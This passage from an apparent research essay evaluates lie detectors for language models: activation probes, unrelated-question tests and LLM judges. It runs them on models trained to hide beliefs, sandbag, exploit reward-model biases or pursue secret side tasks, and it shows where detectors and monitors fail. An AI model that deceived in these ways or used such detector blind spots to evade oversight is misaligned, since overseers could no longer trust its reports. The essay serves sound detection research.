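The developers of the first three families checked only that the models behaved as intended. The Sandbagging Auditing Games paper even says that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". For the next three families, Cooney and colleagues find it hard to rule out that the models learned to map inputs to outputs without any belief behind it. They rate Gender Secret highest, but on their new tasks the Liars' Bench version trained to treat users as male did so only 49% of the time. They conclude that none of the seven families offers enough evidence to test a detector meant to support confident claims about belief.

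The Secret Side Constraint evidence seems stronger than the survey suggests. A model that obeys a new encoded instruction must have decoded it somehow, so it has the ability it denies. But it obeys the instruction and denies the ability in different conversations. The model may have no access to its own ability when someone asks about it, in which case the denial would be a sincere mistake.

Models make mistakes of that kind about themselves. Several of the surveyed families use Llama 3.3 70B, and Cooney's team asked the original version, which has no hidden objective, 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims. It gave four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective. On questions about four of the AuditBench behaviours, it falsely confessed 17.5 to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. If Llama is this unreliable about goals it doesn't have, a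 version trained to have a goal may not know it has one.

The best evidence in the survey comes from a closed model, a version of Claude. Anthropic taught it that the systems scoring its answers had 52 biases, all invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited others that it had only been taught about. It is hard to explain this as memorised responses, though Wang and colleagues still doubt how well the model understands its own goal.

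### How detectors do on trained models

To get a better test, Cooney's team trained 13 models of their own, including the Gender Secret and maths-sandbagging models whose behaviour on new tasks supports a hidden belief. They compared these with ordinary models whose system prompts encouraged them to lie about trivia. They tried four detectors:

- The Apollo probe, named after Apollo Research, reads activations while the model answers. Its training examples are true facts that follow an instruction to be either honest or deceptive.
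- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions detector, which Pacchiardi and colleagues invented, asks 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how probable the model makes each answer.
- The judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript and the model's written reasoning but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

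The researchers trained the first three detectors afresh for each model. All three did much worse on trained lies. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

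Part of the fall comes from setting the thresholds to flag only about 1% of ordinary answers. If the Apollo probe still passes 99% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it catches only about 5% of the lies. With an AUROC of 0.75, it still tends to score lies above honest answers, so a lower threshold would catch more of them.

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the way the researchers chose the lies gave it an advantage. They threw out every answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so each remaining lie came with a written clue that only the judge could read. The judge does badly without such clues. On prompted lies, it scored only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 for the two Qwen models underlying the trained ones, which do. The 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how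 well the judge detects lies when a model doesn't write down what it believes.

The other detectors may score lower on the trained models than on the prompted ones because of how the trained models came to lie or because of what they lie about. To separate these causes, the researchers took a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned to lie and gave it the system prompt they had used to build the Gender Secret models. The prompt stated the user's gender and told the model to deny knowing it. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, so these two detectors fail on this kind of lie even when the model has not been trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, and Cooney's team infer that fine-tuning causes it to score lower on the trained models.

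That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning changed. Training may have made the denial automatic, or moved the signal of lying to where the probe can't detect it. Also, the instruction to deny the truth stayed in the prompted model's context throughout, and the probe may have been responding to that instruction.

Newer results favour the second explanation, at least for some trained models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes, which read many layers and tokens at once, on 163,016 transcripts, and report that they work very well in the setting where the earlier probes failed. In one test, two models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, but the probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. The training transcripts consisted mostly of statements that contradict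 something earlier in the conversation, so the probe is unlikely to have learned to recognise particular hidden goals. This is some of the best evidence so far that a trained model can register its denial as false. The Maria model's training was much narrower, so this result doesn't show that it registers "Sydney" as false.

### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 false answers labeled as lies. Only 400 of the false answers are knowing falsehoods and the rest are reflexes, but the benchmark's makers don't know this. An excellent detector flags 95% of the knowing falsehoods and 5% of everything else, including the reflexes.

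| Answers | Number | Label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehoods | 400 | Lie | 380 |
| Reflexes | 600 | Lie | 30 |
| Honest answers | 1,000 | Honest | 50 |

The detector appears to catch 410 of 1,000 lies, or 41%. It labels 95% of the honest answers as honest, so its balanced accuracy is (0.41 + 0.95)/2 = 0.68. With correct labels, its balanced accuracy would be 0.95.

A detector that catches only 41% of knowing falsehoods can get the same published score. If it also flags 41% of the reflexes and 5% of the honest answers, it too has 410 apparent hits and a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

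More generally, let *q* be the share of labelled lies that are knowing falsehoods. If the detector treats all the other false answers just as it treats honest ones, then

$$\text{BA}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + q\left(\text{BA}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where BA is balanced accuracy. Bad labels shrink the detector's margin over guessing by the factor *q*. The same formula holds for AUROC, so with *q* = 0.4 even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.7.

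The formula also gives a rough check on whether bad labels could explain the results for the 13 trained models. If bad labels were the whole explanation, every detector should keep the same fraction of its margin, because all are scored against the same labels. In balanced accuracy, the Did-You-Lie probe's margin falls from 0.31 to 0.15, so it keeps 48%, while the Apollo probe keeps 6% and the unrelated questions keep none. In AUROC, the three keep 68%, 61% and 28%, respectively. Bad labels may account for some of the decline, but the unrelated questions must also be failing for another reason, which fits their failure on the prompted Gender Secret model.

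### Detectors that recognise the setting

Bad labels can also make a useless detector look perfect. A probe that detects only Maria's name does no better than a program that searches each message for "Maria", and neither would work on a model that lies without the name. Correcting the labels only partly exposes the problem. If 400 of the answers to Maria are knowing falsehoods, the program flags all 400 and correctly passes 1,000 of the other 1,600 answers, so it still scores 0.81.

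Similarly, when models lie on instruction, detectors can rely on the instruction itself. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models. Most of the deceptive answers in the test followed an instruction to deceive. For the few that did not (271 of 2,979 for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger), the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72, compared with at least 0.90 for instructed deception. The overall figures therefore obscured a near-failure on spontaneous lies, which a developer would most want to catch.

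In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues remove this giveaway. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and in a role whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They identified this belief by asking each question five times in the assistant's role. A flat-earther's claim that the Earth is flat therefore counts as a lie even if the model believes it while in the role. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user hears the same falsehood whether or not the model believes it.

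In the ordinary test, every false answer follows a role prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a detector could succeed by reading the prompt alone. In the harder version, the researchers put both answers after the same role prompt. They also built a test in which the false answer obeys a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it, to check whether the probes were reacting to disobedience. The table gives AUROCs for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

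| Probe | Separate prompts | Same role prompt | False answer obeys, true one doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The DolusChat probe was trained on pairs of true and false answers to the same prompt, which probably explains why it still works in the second column, but it fails badly in the third. The researchers' own probe was trained on examples with instructions to give the wrong answer, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 in the second is more impressive, because its training examples contained no roles like the ones in that column.

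Disobedience looks like a better explanation for the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.328 on Llama than the model's belief in its role. A probe that follows that belief should rank the answers backwards, because a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is lying. But von Klinski and colleagues also tested characters who privately hold a false belief, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13, and the probe ranked their true answers above their false ones almost perfectly, at 0.993. Disobedience can't be the only explanation in general, since on Gemma 4 the same probe did almost perfectly on the disobedience test and still scored 0.171 with the shared role prompt.

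The design would suit cue-trained models. Researchers could place "Canberra" and "Sydney" in turn after Maria's signed question and see which one a detector scores as more suspicious. The program that searches for "Maria" would give both the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. However, the default-belief definition counts "Sydney" as a lie whether it is a knowing falsehood, a reflex or a switched belief, much as the general-belief rule does. A detector that passed would recognise answers that contradict the model's default answers, but it might still not respond to lying in the narrower sense.

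### Lies that no one trained in

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that reflexes may also affect benchmarks that don't use cue-trained models. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled answers from ordinary models in 12 settings that tempt a model to say false things. In one setting, a chess program is told that its developer will delete it if it plays too well. They asked each question neutrally, then under pressure, and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 then reviewed these cases with full information about how they arose, and about 25% of the labels changed.

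They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. Transfer depended on how similar the settings looked. Training on false denials of one ability helped models report deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

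Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the model may have no access to the causes of its own answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught models that a star marks the right option. A model then picked a starred wrong answer and justified it by the content of the question, perhaps without any record that the star had influenced its choice. The second is that the context changed what the model believed. The third is that some labelled lies are reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may switch to the user's view because of how the user framed the question, without choosing to mislead anyone. A detector trained on such labels would learn to spot agreement with the user.

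Hopkins and colleagues cite one set of labels in support of the reflex explanation, from a test of whether models go easier on text presented as their own. GPT-5 changed 46% of those labels, which is good evidence that the labels were poor but weaker evidence of reflexes. The researchers note that adding a hint sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction, and the original labelling would have counted random changes towards the user's view as lies.

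Another, simpler explanation for poor transfer is that detectors fit the details of their training examples. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on the instructed lies in Liars' Bench. The probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on new instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds. More training data tended to make transfer slightly worse. The AUROC was only 0.49 on Llama's harm-pressure choices. Cooney's team had disputed a third of the lie labels in that part of the benchmark. But if the other two thirds are real lies, a perfect detector could still reach about 0.83, so bad labels alone would not explain a score near chance.

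### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave cue-trained models out of benchmarks. Cooney and colleagues advise against test models whose lying may be reflexive, such as most password-locked ones. Smith and colleagues would test detectors only on clearly strategic deception, because a detector that works perfectly on that might not respond to reflexes, and mixing the two would make the detector look worse than it is. But exclusion leaves mostly instructed and pressured lies, which have their own problems. Instructions reveal the lie, roleplay may change the model's beliefs, and pressure may also produce reflexes. Exclusion also removes models that are useful for studying what a detector reacts to, because their makers know exactly when the models will answer falsely.

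Benchmarks could instead rename their target "known falsehood" and drop any claim about deception. This would settle some disputes about which flags count as errors. *Position* (2026) tested published deception probes on jokes, "wrong answers only" games and actors' lines, all labelled honest, and found that the probes often flagged them. These are false alarms for a deception detector, but many would be correct for a detector of known falsehoods, since playing such a game means giving answers known to be wrong. Benchmark designers therefore have to specify which of the two they want to detect before anyone can count errors.

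The new name still includes the word "known", so the question of belief remains. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this question in their training data by using falsehoods that contradict clear evidence in the conversation, such as a model misreporting the result of a tool it has just used. They estimate that under 1% of their labels are wrong. In other cases they accept other signs of belief, such as the model telling the truth once researchers remove whatever pressure they expect to cause the false answer, changing as little else as possible. Maria's signature arguably counts as such a pressure, and without it the model says "Canberra". By this test the model believes "Canberra" while talking to Maria, even if her name has in fact switched its belief. The test assumes that removing the signature does not change the belief, which is the point in dispute.

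Reporting results separately would take little effort and help immediately. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) makes a related case for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception, and evaluates them on ten datasets. A benchmark could give one score for instructed lies, one for spontaneous lies and one for cue-trained models, with the last broken down by how well researchers have verified what the model believes. In the worked example, the excellent and the poor detector have the same overall score, but even a small verified set can separate them. Out of 100 answers that researchers have confirmed as knowing falsehoods, the excellent detector would flag about 95 and the poor one about 41.

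These remedies are circular because they require researchers to verify what a model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can't be sure of their labels without a reliable way to do this, and if they had one, they would already have a lie detector.

The circularity is less damaging than it sounds, because researchers can set the labels using information that the detector under test will not have. Doctors evaluate a blood test for cancer by comparing it with biopsies, although a biopsy also detects cancer. Similarly, researchers can establish what a model believes from its written reasoning, training history and behaviour on other tasks, then give the detector only the activations behind the final answer. Hollinsworth's team did this when they removed the reasoning from the two models' denials.

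The selection of lies for the test is still biased. A biopsy can confirm only tumours that somebody has found, and these may be easier for the blood test to detect than the rest. Likewise, a lie that leaves traces in written reasoning may also leave stronger traces in the activations. Cooney's team call for research on how far lies that one method can detect are also easier for other methods to detect. Until somebody measures this, a high score on verified lies may overestimate how well a detector would do on a model that hides its beliefs everywhere. A low score is more informative, because the detector has failed on lies that were probably among the easier ones to detect.

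### Uses that don't depend on the word "lie"

A developer might argue that the distinction between lies, reflexes and sincere mistakes matters little in practice. A detector that finds false answers is useful in all three cases, because a pupil who learns from an app that Australia's capital is Sydney is equally misinformed in each.

The reply holds for finding and fixing bad behaviour. A company that searches a million conversations for false statements can check whatever the detector flags without a theory of what the model believed. The reply also holds for monitoring AI agents. Hollinsworth's team gave agents a task along with a secret side task, and labelled each step by which task it served. These labels depend on what the agent did, so a dispute about belief wouldn't change them. The team's best probe picked out the side-task steps with an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest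 monitor that read only the agent's actions.

The reply holds less well where nobody can check the answer, as with a claim about an untested chemical compound. The detector can then rely only on information in the model, so its makers have to ask again whether the model represents its false statements as false. The reply also fails for a developer who wants to penalise lies during training, because a detector that detects little except instructions to deceive would leave many spontaneous lies unpunished.

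The reply fails for claims about what a model believes. Cooney's team give as an example the claim that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Suppose that, before testing, a developer puts the chance of such a hidden goal at 20%. The model denies having the goal, and the detector raises no alarm. If the detector catches 95% of knowing falsehoods and flags 5% of honest answers, the remaining probability that the model is lying is

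$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.013$$

If it catches only 41%, the figure is about 0.13. Only the first detector supports the claim, and a developer who knows just that their detector scored 0.68 on a benchmark with unverified labels can't tell which one they have.
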